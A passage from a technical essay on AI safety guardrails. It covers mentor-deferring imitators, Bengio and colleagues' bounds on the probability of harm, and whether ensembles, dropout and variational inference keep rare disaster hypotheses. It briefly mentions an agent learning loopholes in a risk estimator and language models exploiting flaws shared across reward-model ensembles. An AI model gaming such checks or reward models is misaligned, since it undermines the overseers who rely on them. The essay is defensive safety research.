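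| Specialities and star both at 2/3 | 1 in 230 trillion | 0.074 | No |

The cut-off is close to 1 in 100 trillion, so the last model just misses it. The lowest probability among the remaining models is 0.111, half the true probability. The imitator uses this value, which comes from a model with a relative weight of $2^{-22}$.

Across all sixteen possible recommendations, the minimum probabilities add up to 10/27, so the imitator asks the demonstrator about 63% of the time when client 2 wants a restaurant. With $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, the set would exclude the models with two errors, and the figure would fall to 48%.

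If ten independent draws from the same posterior replace the exact set, the chance that any of them is a model with specialities at 2/3 is about 1 in 420,000. With a probability of more than 99.99%, all ten give the true probabilities for client 2. In that case the minimum is 0.222, the minimum probabilities for all the recommendations add up to 1, and the probability of asking drops from 63% to zero. A 95% chance of including the model that set the minimum of 0.111 would take about 12.6 million draws, roughly 24 times the number of models in the whole collection, so checking every model would be less work.

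Losing the improbable model would do no harm here. The ten draws agree because the data have identified the truth, so an imitator using them would copy the demonstrator exactly. The exact imitator keeps asking her about a client when it no longer needs her help. If the travel agency were the only evidence, a small sample would look better than the exact imitator.

The samples do worse when the early data are unrepresentative. In a smaller version with one client and one feature, the demonstrator picks a starred restaurant with probability 2/3 each night. Suppose she happens to pick one on each of the first six nights, which has a probability of about 9%. The false model "always a star" then has a weight of 0.918, the true model 0.081 and the remaining model 0.001.

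The exact imitator keeps all three hypotheses, asks with probability 2/3, and soon sees a night without a star. If engineers instead draw ten models at this point and keep them fixed, there is a 43% chance that all ten are "always a star". If so, their imitator books a starred restaurant every night and never asks, so it never gets the data that would correct it. Six nights later the client has had twelve starred restaurants in a row, and she quits. Such a run is about 130 times as likely under "always a star" as under her real tastes.

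Drawing ten fresh models every night helps, but the chance of six more nights without a question is still 27%, compared with 0.14% for the exact imitator. The hypothesis the ten draws miss has 8% of the posterior, so it isn't very improbable.

### How much the theorems add

The paper also limits how often the imitator asks. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big)$$

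The total on the left is finite, so $\theta$ must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may still ask infinitely often. The travel agency has 17 actions, including the empty one, and the right-hand side comes to about $2\times10^{50}$. The left-hand side can't exceed 32,768 over the whole run because no probability is above 1. The theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to help predict how many questions the imitator will ask, and the experiment is the only evidence that 487 is typical.

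Another theorem limits the probability that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. It assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and it covers only histories in which the true model stays in the set. The bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. For the travel agency, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The theorem is much more useful for things the demonstrator would never do. If she never books a starless restaurant for a certain client, the imitator won't either.

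Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which usually raises the true model's weight quickly and allows a larger $\alpha$. In their example, this fails when each false model matches the true one except at a single step, a different step for each model, so every observation eliminates only one false model. Disaster hypotheses are much like these false models, since each differs from the truth only at its own event.

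### From imitation to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same rule to theories of the world that give a probability of harm for each action. They explain it with a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member who correctly predicts harm is outnumbered, but the highest estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the correct member's.

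Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $H$ for harm and $x$ for the proposed action and its context. If $\alpha < \delta\,w(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every $x$,

$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}^{\alpha}_t}P(H\mid x,\tau)$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{\alpha}_t$ is the set of theories that pass the imitator's test for weight. The data may depend on the agent's own earlier actions.

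A weaker version of the bound needs no set. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior weight and its probability of harm, divided by $\delta\,w(\tau^*)$. This division makes the bound nearly useless in practice. With 1,024 theories of equal prior weight and $\delta = 0.05$, it multiplies the largest product by 20,480. A theory with a posterior weight of 0.1 and a 1% chance of harm then gives a bound of about 20, although a probability can't exceed 1.

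A third version assumes the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability without dividing it by anything. This is a valid upper bound after enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

This product rule has no cut-off on weight, but it can still miss an unlikely hypothesis that predicts certain disaster when a likely one predicts a small ordinary risk. In the valve example, suppose the fitted model gives opening both valves a 0.1% chance of harm and has a weight of 0.97, for a product of about 0.001. The disaster hypothesis predicts certain harm and has a weight of 0.03, so its product is larger and the guardrail rejects the action. If the disaster hypothesis instead has the weight from the 20-bit case, about $4.8\times10^{-7}$, the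 fitted model has the larger product and the guardrail uses its 0.1% chance of harm.

### The exploding slot machine in more detail

The ten-armed slot machine suits a comparison of these rules because a computer can update all 1,024 hypotheses exactly. Bengio describes the experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as toy settings chosen to have that property. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. Bengio and colleagues set the explosion threshold to the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many simulated episodes. An arm whose mean reward equals the threshold explodes half the time, so the most profitable arms are usually the most dangerous.

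They compared the worst-case and averaging guardrails with one that uses the product rule and one that "cheats" by using the hidden list. The agent often died even under the cheating guardrail when the limit allowed a 10% chance of explosion per pull. Twenty-five pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of dying, so perfect knowledge doesn't keep the agent safe if the limit is too loose for the length of the episode. The agent also died often under the averaging guardrail at looser limits, and it generally earned less than under the cheating one. The product-rule guardrail was about as conservative as the worst-case guardrail with a very large credible set, although the experiment broke its assumption of independent data.

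Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion, using an agent that pulled arms uniformly at random, with no rejections and no deaths. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1-1024\alpha$. This bound is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, and the measured frequency was well above it for larger values of $\alpha$.

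The good overall frequency at large $\alpha$ came from the safer arms, because a large $\alpha$ means a small set, which usually underestimated the 50% arms. Anyone who tests a substitute for the exact set by its average coverage could overlook the same problem, and most applications would have no exact calculation to reveal it.

The experiment doesn't approximate the posterior, so it can't show what happens when a neural network estimates the set of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They worry, among other things, that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

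### The later work averages instead

Later research relies less on the worst case over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would keep a Bayesian posterior over competing theories to avoid overconfident predictions. The guardrail in the 2026 version of the design uses only the average over that posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to estimate this average directly. The guardrail would block an output if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it were too far above those from giving no answer.

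Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem addresses a different failure from the one in the valve example. Training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm across many queries, as if it were pursuing a goal. The theorem bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of such predictors among randomly initialised predictors at any given level of training loss, and the other is how much training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, partly because the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They give requirements for the design, but no experiment has tested it yet.

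The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures safety against the posterior rather than the true world, and does not establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a hazard. For an event that has never happened, whether the posterior reflects the hazard may depend almost entirely on the prior.

Averaging can still stop the plant controller if hypotheses that predict disaster have enough posterior weight. Suppose leaving the valves alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and opening both has the same chance under every theory except the disaster hypothesis. If the disaster hypothesis has a weight of 3%, opening both valves raises the odds of harm about 310-fold, which any sensible threshold would block. With the 20-bit weight, the odds rise by only about half a percent, so even a perfect estimate of the average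 would let the controller open both valves.

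## Deep ensembles as samples from the posterior

Taking the worst case over several networks, unlike averaging them, can stop the plant controller even if the disaster hypothesis has almost no weight, as long as one network predicts the disaster. Engineers usually get those networks from a deep ensemble and often treat its members as draws from the posterior. Even under that assumption, the valve example required 6.3 million draws for a 20-bit event. Real ensembles probably do worse, because training seems to produce strange hypotheses even less often than sampling from the posterior would.

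### How an ensemble approximates a posterior

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised deep ensembles in 2017. Their ensemble members share an architecture and a dataset, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still calls deep ensembles the gold standard.

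Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights. As McAfee and Barnes (2025) explain in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, minimising the combined loss is then the same as looking for the weights with the highest posterior density, if the prior over weights is a bell curve centred on zero. Each member ends up at a local peak of the posterior. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the resulting approximation as

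$$q(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta(\theta-\theta_k)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a network, $\theta_k$ for those of the $k$th trained member, and $\delta$ for a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single value.

A deep ensemble differs from the posterior in two ways. First, every member counts equally, whereas a fair sampler would land near each peak with a probability proportional to the evidence for it, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). Second, each member is a single point, so the ensemble leaves out every network that fits the data well but isn't exactly at a peak. McAfee and Barnes note that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior.

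A small model of the plant shows what can go missing. Let $a$ be 1 when valve A is open and 0 when it is closed, and let $b$ do the same for valve B. Each member predicts the reward as

$$\hat r = w_A\,a + w_B\,b + w_{AB}\,ab$$

With $w_A = w_B = 0.5$ and $w_{AB} = -1$, the prediction is 0.5 for either valve alone and 0 for both, so this collection contains a model that predicts disaster. But the records never show both valves open, so $ab$ is 0 on every recorded step and $w_{AB}$ has no effect on the fit. Given enough data, $w_A$ and $w_B$ settle at about 0.5. Only the penalty acts on $w_{AB}$, and it pulls the weight to 0. Every member therefore predicts a reward of about 1.0 for opening both valves, whatever its random start and however many members the ensemble has.

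No data bear on $w_{AB}$, so its true posterior is the same as its prior. If that prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 2.3% of the posterior probability is on values that predict less than 0.5 for the joint opening. Ten independent draws from the posterior would include at least one such prediction 21% of the time, but the ensemble would never include one.

A real network's posterior has many peaks, and ensemble members at different peaks disagree somewhat, as in the earlier ensemble that predicted 0.78, 0.8 and 0.83. To also represent the uncertainty around each peak, we can replace each member with a distribution over nearby weights. In the three-weight model, a bell curve around the peak would recover the posterior for $w_{AB}$ exactly.

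Jordahn and colleagues tried this repair on real networks that classify images, judge the sentiment of sentences and predict a property of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, built ensembles of up to 20 from them, and compared plain ensembles with ones that had width around each member. Width helped single networks, but at 20 members the plain ensembles beat almost all the widened ones on test data like the training data. The widened ensembles did slightly better on unfamiliar data. Engineers who choose a method by its score on familiar data would therefore tend to choose the plain ensemble, even though the controller needs the width for unfamiliar situations.

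### Why training doesn't produce the disaster hypothesis

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. The true world-model $\mu$ and the disaster hypothesis $\mu_E$ fit the records equally well, so the data can't push a network towards one over the other. The network's prediction for opening both valves together depends on its starting weights and on how far what it learned from single valves generalizes to the pair.

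Training can greatly change a network's predictions for actions that are not in its data. In the three-weight model, a network that starts with all its weights near 0 predicts almost no reward for opening both valves. This initial pessimism is an accident of the starting weights. Training then raises $w_A$ and $w_B$ to 0.5 to match the single-valve records, and this alone lifts the prediction for opening both valves from about 0 to about 1, although the data contain no case of it.

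Lucky starting weights could in principle lead a network to predict the missing disaster, but networks with random weights tend towards functions of a certain complexity, which depends on their design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, are popular partly because they tend towards low complexity, which often suits the task. A disaster hypothesis needs an exception to an otherwise simple pattern, because each valve is fine alone but the two together are ruinous.

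An experiment by Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, gives some idea of how much such an exception lowers a network's prior probability. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the ordinary way, and a "poisoned" one with an extra term in the loss that encouraged it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images. For each network, they then estimated the probability that random starting weights would fall in the region of weights that gives nearly the same behaviour. By the end of training, this probability was lower for the poisoned network.

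The difference could matter enormously, because these probabilities are tiny, with exponents in the millions for the image classifiers. If one network has a probability of $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and another has $10^{-1{,}000{,}100}$, their exponents differ by only a hundredth of a percent, but the first network is $10^{100}$ times as likely as the second. A 20-bit description makes $\mu_E$ only about a million times less likely than $\mu$, but encoding the same exception in a neural network could reduce the network's probability by a far larger factor.

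The comparison with $\mu_E$ is loose. The poisoned network has to fail on images similar to those it gets right, which probably requires a more contorted function than failing on inputs unlike its training data. Scherlis and Belrose also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. But the experiment shows that gradient descent can find a network that fits the data and goes badly wrong elsewhere, if the loss includes an added term that rewards those errors.

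### How closely SGD follows the posterior

Researchers have long suspected that SGD samples from something like a posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a fixed step size, which moves towards a good solution and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the parameter values it visits approximate a posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered (sharper or flatter) version of the posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. A disaster hypothesis in a region that SGD can't reach would then be missing from the ensemble, whatever its posterior weight.

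In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly measured how closely trained networks match samples from the posterior. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times from different random starts to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run stopped once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images and treated each of the roughly $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible patterns of labels as a separate function. They then drew a million functions from an estimate of the posterior.

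The two samples matched closely. In both, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and a given function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. Mingard and colleagues conclude that trained networks generalise well mainly because of the network's design, which determines the prior over functions, and that SGD has only a secondary effect.

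This is good evidence that ensemble members are typical of the posterior, but $\mu_E$ is not typical. In the 20-bit case, a million fair draws would have only a 38% chance of including it. The functions that SGD never found held 0.04% of the posterior, over 800 times the weight of $\mu_E$. Even perfect agreement between SGD and the posterior would leave the question open, because the experiment counts two networks as the same function if they label the 100 test images alike. If the test set had no example of event $E$, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ would count as the same function.

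The match is much worse in another case from the same paper. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and vanishingly small steps. Ten million samples missed functions that together held 22.5% of the posterior. This surprised them, and they suspected that the tiny steps were the cause.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, challenge the idea that SGD has only a secondary effect. They object that the posterior estimate used by Mingard and colleagues requires infinitely wide networks, and they instead sampled networks of ordinary width. They drew random weights repeatedly and kept the networks that classified 16 training images of zeros and sevens correctly, until they had 2,000. These networks are fair samples from a posterior that excludes any network with a training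 error. They also trained 2,000 networks of the same design with SGD on the same 16 images.

The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and the SGD networks 96.3%. Other researchers had earlier found little difference, but Peleg and Hein trace that result to unusually large starting weights, which made SGD stall early and reach only 83.6%. Making the networks wider improved the SGD networks and left the random ones about the same, which also suggests that SGD has a bias of its own.

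This bias is usually welcome, but it is a problem for a pessimistic agent because SGD concentrates on a small, well-behaved part of the posterior. A disaster hypothesis would look like one of the odder random networks, which fit every training example and get many other things wrong. Sixteen images are too few to show how large the gap would be for a network trained on a big dataset. If the gap remains, the engineers would need more than 6.3 million SGD-trained networks.

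### Members that share an error

An ensemble can lack a rare hypothesis, and its members can also share an error that the data could have corrected. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. The data came from 90 runs of a physics simulator that varied only in the thicknesses of two steel parts, with 85 runs used for training and five for testing.

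Chavare followed one point on the front of the beam through 101 time steps and checked how often the simulator's output fell within two standard deviations of the ensemble's average. If the ensemble's uncertainty were accurate, this would happen about 95% of the time.

| Test run | Average error of the ten networks | Width of the band | Time steps inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
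| 37 | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 83 | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 5 | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |

The networks' errors were small compared with the beam's movement of about 180 mm at this point. But in runs 16 and 37, nine of them made almost identical predictions with the same small bias, so the true curve was outside their narrow band nearly all the time. A single network with dropout was less accurate, but its wider band contained the true curve at every step.

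The better coverage in the other three runs came from a tenth network that had trained badly. Its error was 6.69%, while the other nine had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, and its disagreement with them widened the band. A real posterior would give such a poor fit much less weight than the one-tenth it gets in the ensemble. The worst case over the ten members would often be this network's prediction, so the caution would come from a training failure. $\mu_E$, by contrast, fits the data as well as the truth does.

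This is a small study by one author, with five test runs and one measuring point. In the three runs with wide bands, one part is listed as thicker than the paper's stated upper limit of 2.6 mm. If this isn't a labelling mistake, the ensemble's members disagreed more when they had to extrapolate, as its users would hope.

A larger study from NVIDIA shows similar signs of shared error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict the airflow over cars with fastback bodies, then tested them on estate cars. The first network's drag predictions for the estate cars were off by 9.7% on average. If the five networks had made independent errors of about that size, averaging their predictions would have cut the error to roughly 4.3%. The ensemble's actual error was 9.9%, which suggests the networks were mostly wrong in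 the same direction.

Engineers can correct bands that are too narrow by measuring the ensemble's errors on held-out data and stretching every band by the same factor. Tangsali and colleagues found that this brought coverage close to its target for new fastback cars. In the valve example, the three predictions of 0.78, 0.8 and 0.83 have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The band would have to reach about 15 standard deviations below the average to fall under 0.5 and stop the controller. The held-out records contain only single-valve steps, so measuring errors on them wouldn't justify stretching the band that far.

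Disagreement between ensemble members is still often a useful warning. McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks on simulated climate data from 1850 to 1949 to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and then ran them on data from later, warmer decades. As the climate moved away from the training data, the members disagreed more and their errors grew. In that study the whole pattern of inputs shifted gradually, whereas a controller that opens two familiar valves together changes its inputs very little, so the members are less likely to disagree.

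An agent that optimises against an ensemble makes shared errors worse, because it looks for plans that every member overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied this with ensembles of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both worked better than single reward models. But the language models still learned to exploit flaws that all the members shared, since taking the lowest score in the ensemble can't correct a flaw that inflates every score.

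### Building disagreement in

If ordinary training doesn't produce the disagreement, engineers can build it in. In the three-weight model, they would have to start $w_{AB}$ at a different value in each ensemble member and keep those values different through training.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed one way to do this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one where there are data, but much of the fixed network's random output remains elsewhere. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Pearce and colleagues (2020), get a similar effect by changing the penalty so that it pulls each member's weights towards that member's own random starting point, or anchor, instead of towards 0.

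In the three-weight model, both methods give exactly what a fair posterior draw would. The data fix the total effect of each valve at 0.5, and each member keeps its own random $w_{AB}$. How much this helps depends on the standard deviation the engineers choose for that weight:

| Standard deviation of $w_{AB}$ | Chance that one member predicts below 0.5 for both valves | Chance that at least one of ten does | Members needed for a 95% chance |
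|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 350,000 | about 10 million |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 21% | 131 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 82% | 18 |
| 1 | 31% | 97.5% | 9 |

With a wide enough prior, a modest ensemble would usually stop the controller. It can also cover many events at once. Suppose the plant has ten valves and the mentor has never opened any two of them together, leaving 45 untested pairs, each with its own interaction weight. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and ten members, about eight of the pairs would have no member predicting less than 0.5. The controller looks for the plan with the best worst case, so it would choose one of those eight. With 40 members, there would be a 95% chance that every pair has at least one member predicting less than 0.5. For 1,000 valves and about 500,000 pairs, 94 members would be enough for the same chance.

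This is a strong argument for prior functions. Each member gives a random prediction for every untested pair at once, whereas $\mu_E$ covers only one event, so the number of members needed grows very slowly with the number of dangers. The prediction for a pair also lasts until somebody tries that pair, so the engineers don't have to keep drawing new members.

The argument relies on every pair having its own weight, but a neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for different situations. The random network that serves as a prior function is also biased toward simple functions, as *Neural Redshift* describes, so its output tends to change gradually as the input changes. Suppose a pipe bursts when the total flow passes 90% of capacity and the records go up to 89%. If a member's prediction can change by at most 0.05 per percentage point, a member that correctly predicts 0.5 at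 89% can't predict less than 0.45 at 90%, and can't reach 0 until 99%. The members would disagree strongly only when the flow was far outside the records. The safety theorem, by contrast, still applies when a dangerous situation closely resembles a safe one.

The random guesses are also less pessimistic than $\mu_E$. A member with a low $w_{AB}$ predicts a poor reward while both valves are open, but $\mu_E$ predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Suppose a plan opens both valves for one step to reach a setting where every member predicts a reward of 0.51 per step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a member that predicts zero reward for the joint step still values the plan at 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.505. This is more than the 0.5 from opening one valve at a time, so the controller opens both. Under $\mu_E$, the plan is worth 0. A network that receives the whole history as input could represent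 a permanent loss, but a random function of the history is unlikely to drop to zero after one event and stay there.

Repulsive ensembles add a force that pushes the members apart during training. If the force acts on the weights, it works well in the three-weight model, because the data fix $w_A$ and $w_B$ and only $w_{AB}$ is free to spread out. In a real network, it may achieve nothing, because two networks with the same hidden units in a different order have very different weights but make identical predictions. Pushing the predictions apart avoids that problem, but only for the inputs on which the method compares them. If it compares the members only on recorded steps, it has no effect on $w_{AB}$.

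Some of these methods provably converge to the true posterior, but McAfee and Barnes report that even those don't beat plain ensembles in practice. Such comparisons mostly use ordinary test data, so they are weak evidence about whether the extra diversity would help a pessimistic agent.

The last method produces the predictions most like disasters. Engineers can choose inputs outside the data and train the members to disagree about them as much as possible while still fitting the data. If the joint opening is one of those inputs and rewards lie between 0 and 1, two members are enough to produce such a prediction, because one moves towards predicting 1 and the other towards 0. The poisoned image classifier suggests that gradient descent can train a real network to do this.

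If the engineers use every untested pair, one member could end up predicting zero reward for all of them. It would resemble the broad hypothesis that anything new leads to disaster, except that one safe new action wouldn't eliminate it. If the mentor safely opens valves A and C together, retraining corrects the member's prediction for that pair, but the disagreement term keeps pushing its predictions for the other untested pairs towards 0. The member would keep predicting disaster for A and B, as the narrow hypothesis does, unless the correction also raised its predictions for similar pairs.

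But engineers have to supply the inputs, and if they think to include opening both valves together, they could simply forbid it, as before. They could use random inputs instead, but if the controller works from camera images, these would mostly be visual noise. Ensemble members that disagree about noise may still agree about a clear picture of two open valves.

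## Dropout, variational inference and Gaussian processes

Each network in an ensemble has a single setting of its weights, which is why every member of the three-weight model ends up with the same $w_{AB}$. Dropout and variational inference replace that single setting with a distribution over weights, and each requires training only one network.

### Dropout draws many networks from one

Engineers first used dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on afterwards. In each layer, a pass uses the weights

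$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

where training has fixed $M$, and each $z_j$ is drawn afresh for every pass and is 0 if unit $j$ is off. The average over passes is the prediction, and the spread indicates how uncertain it is. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that a system could pass uncertain cases to a human, much as the pessimistic agent defers to its mentor.

The three-weight model has the inputs $a$, $b$ and $ab$. Suppose dropout turns each input off with a 10% chance in any pass. After training, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are again about 0.5 and $w_{AB}$ is 0, so only the first two inputs affect the prediction.

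| Prediction in one pass | Valve A alone | Both valves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | never | 81% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 18% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% |

This model is ten times as likely to predict zero reward for the familiar action as for the new one. In every pass, opening both valves scores at least as well as opening one, so taking the worst case over more passes never makes the controller prefer opening a single valve.

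Larger networks can do better. In Chavare's crash simulations, the dropout network's wide band contained the true curve at every time step. But *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) reports that the dropout samples stayed close to their mean in one regression task, and suggests that dropout only makes local changes to a single fitted network.

The spread may also fail to shrink when it should. In their paper on prior functions, Osband and colleagues prove that copying every record any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average loss, which the copies don't affect. They admit the case is somewhat contrived. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that the Bayesian interpretation with a fixed prior requires the weight penalty to shrink as the data grow,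 but Osband and colleagues' result holds it fixed.

A smaller penalty doesn't help in the three-weight model. Even with no penalty and a million records of valve A, 10% of passes predict zero reward for it. The exact agent stops deferring because the pessimistic value of familiar behaviour approaches its real value, but in this model the pessimistic value would never approach the real one. Engineers would have to lower the dropout rate as data accumulate. Some later versions of dropout learn the rate from the data.

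### Why variational inference loses the small peak

Gal and Ghahramani justify dropout as a form of variational inference. This method approximates the posterior $p$ with a simpler distribution $q$, chosen from some family to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

The divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ match, and large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has very little. Nobody can compute $p$ for a large network, so engineers minimise an equivalent quantity:

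$$-\int q(\theta)\ln p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first term is small when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

The most common family, mean-field, gives each weight its own independent bell curve. In the three-weight model, $w_{AB}$ has no effect on the fit, so its distribution under $q$ depends only on the second term and matches the prior. This is better than an ordinary ensemble, whose members all have $w_{AB}$ at 0.

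Now give $w_{AB}$ a prior with two narrow peaks. One, near 0, has 99.9% of the probability and means that the valves don't interact. The other, near −1, has 0.1% and means that opening both gives no reward. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The records never show both valves open, so the posterior for $w_{AB}$ has the same two peaks. A single bell curve has to choose between them:

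| Choice of $q$ | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|
| Match the large peak | 0.001 |
| Match the small peak | 6.9 |
| Centre on the large peak and widen to a standard deviation of 0.3 | about 14 |

The wide curve scores worst because it puts much of its probability in the gap, where the posterior has almost none. Variational inference therefore picks the curve that matches the large peak. A draw from that curve would have to be ten standard deviations from the mean to predict less than 0.5 for the joint opening. A thousand draws from the posterior itself would have a 63% chance of including at least one from the small peak.

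A two-peaked $q$ could represent both, but this would lower the variational loss very little. Dropping a hypothesis with posterior weight $w$ and otherwise matching the posterior raises the loss by $-\ln(1-w)$, which is almost exactly $w$ when $w$ is small. For the disaster hypothesis in the 20-bit case, the increase is about $4.8\times10^{-7}$, which noise in training would swamp.

Gal and Ghahramani stress that dropout's own $q$ has many peaks. But these peaks all come from switching off parts of one set of weights, so if training has left $w_{AB}$ at 0, none of them has $w_{AB}$ at −1.

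A single bell curve fitted by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead would also give almost no probability to predictions below 0.5. It would have the same mean and variance as the posterior, so its standard deviation would be only 0.059, and any prediction below 0.5 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

### Too much confidence between the data

Suppose the plant has run a pump at low and high speeds, and its pipes resonate at a middle speed nobody has tried. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with one hidden layer can't be more uncertain at the middle speed than at both of the others. The result assumes ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. The variance of the prediction is then

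$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $w_i$ is the random output weight of hidden unit $i$, $b$ is a constant offset, $a_i(x)$ changes linearly with the input, and $\psi$ replaces negative values with 0. As the speed rises, each squared term is either flat or curves upwards, so a sum of such terms can't have a hump in the middle. The terms simply add up because dropout switches units off independently, whereas correlated weights could produce a hump.

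If the standard deviation is 0.02 at both the low and high speeds, it is at most 0.02 at the middle speed. Foong and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit for mean-field inference along certain lines. The theorem doesn't apply to opening both valves, because that case is beyond the single-valve records rather than between them.

The exact posterior doesn't have this problem. On a dataset with two clusters, Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with a slow, accurate sampler and with exact calculations for an infinitely wide network. The sampler and the exact calculations both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them.

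Foong and colleagues also prove that two hidden layers are enough for either approximation to represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, but training didn't find the right pattern. Between the clusters, both approximations were often overconfident by a factor of ten, and extra layers didn't help. Even when variational training started from a distribution with the right uncertainty, it removed that uncertainty.

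Each method then chose which data to learn from, using a dataset of 11,934 records of a ship's propulsion system. It started with five random records and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one it was least certain about. The table compares the resulting test errors with those from random choices, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen / random | Four hidden layers: chosen / random |
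|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide network | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the approximate methods did far worse than choosing records at random, because they kept choosing from some clusters and ignored others. An agent that asked its mentor only when such a network was uncertain could likewise keep asking about some kinds of situations and ignore others that it should ask about.

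An older approximation fits one bell curve to the posterior around a trained network, treating the network's output as linear in its weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that this method captures uncertainty between clusters of data far better than mean-field inference, although it is harder to scale. It also reports that the standard benchmark data splits don't test for this kind of uncertainty. But one bell curve would still miss the disaster peak at −1.

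### Would a better sampler help?

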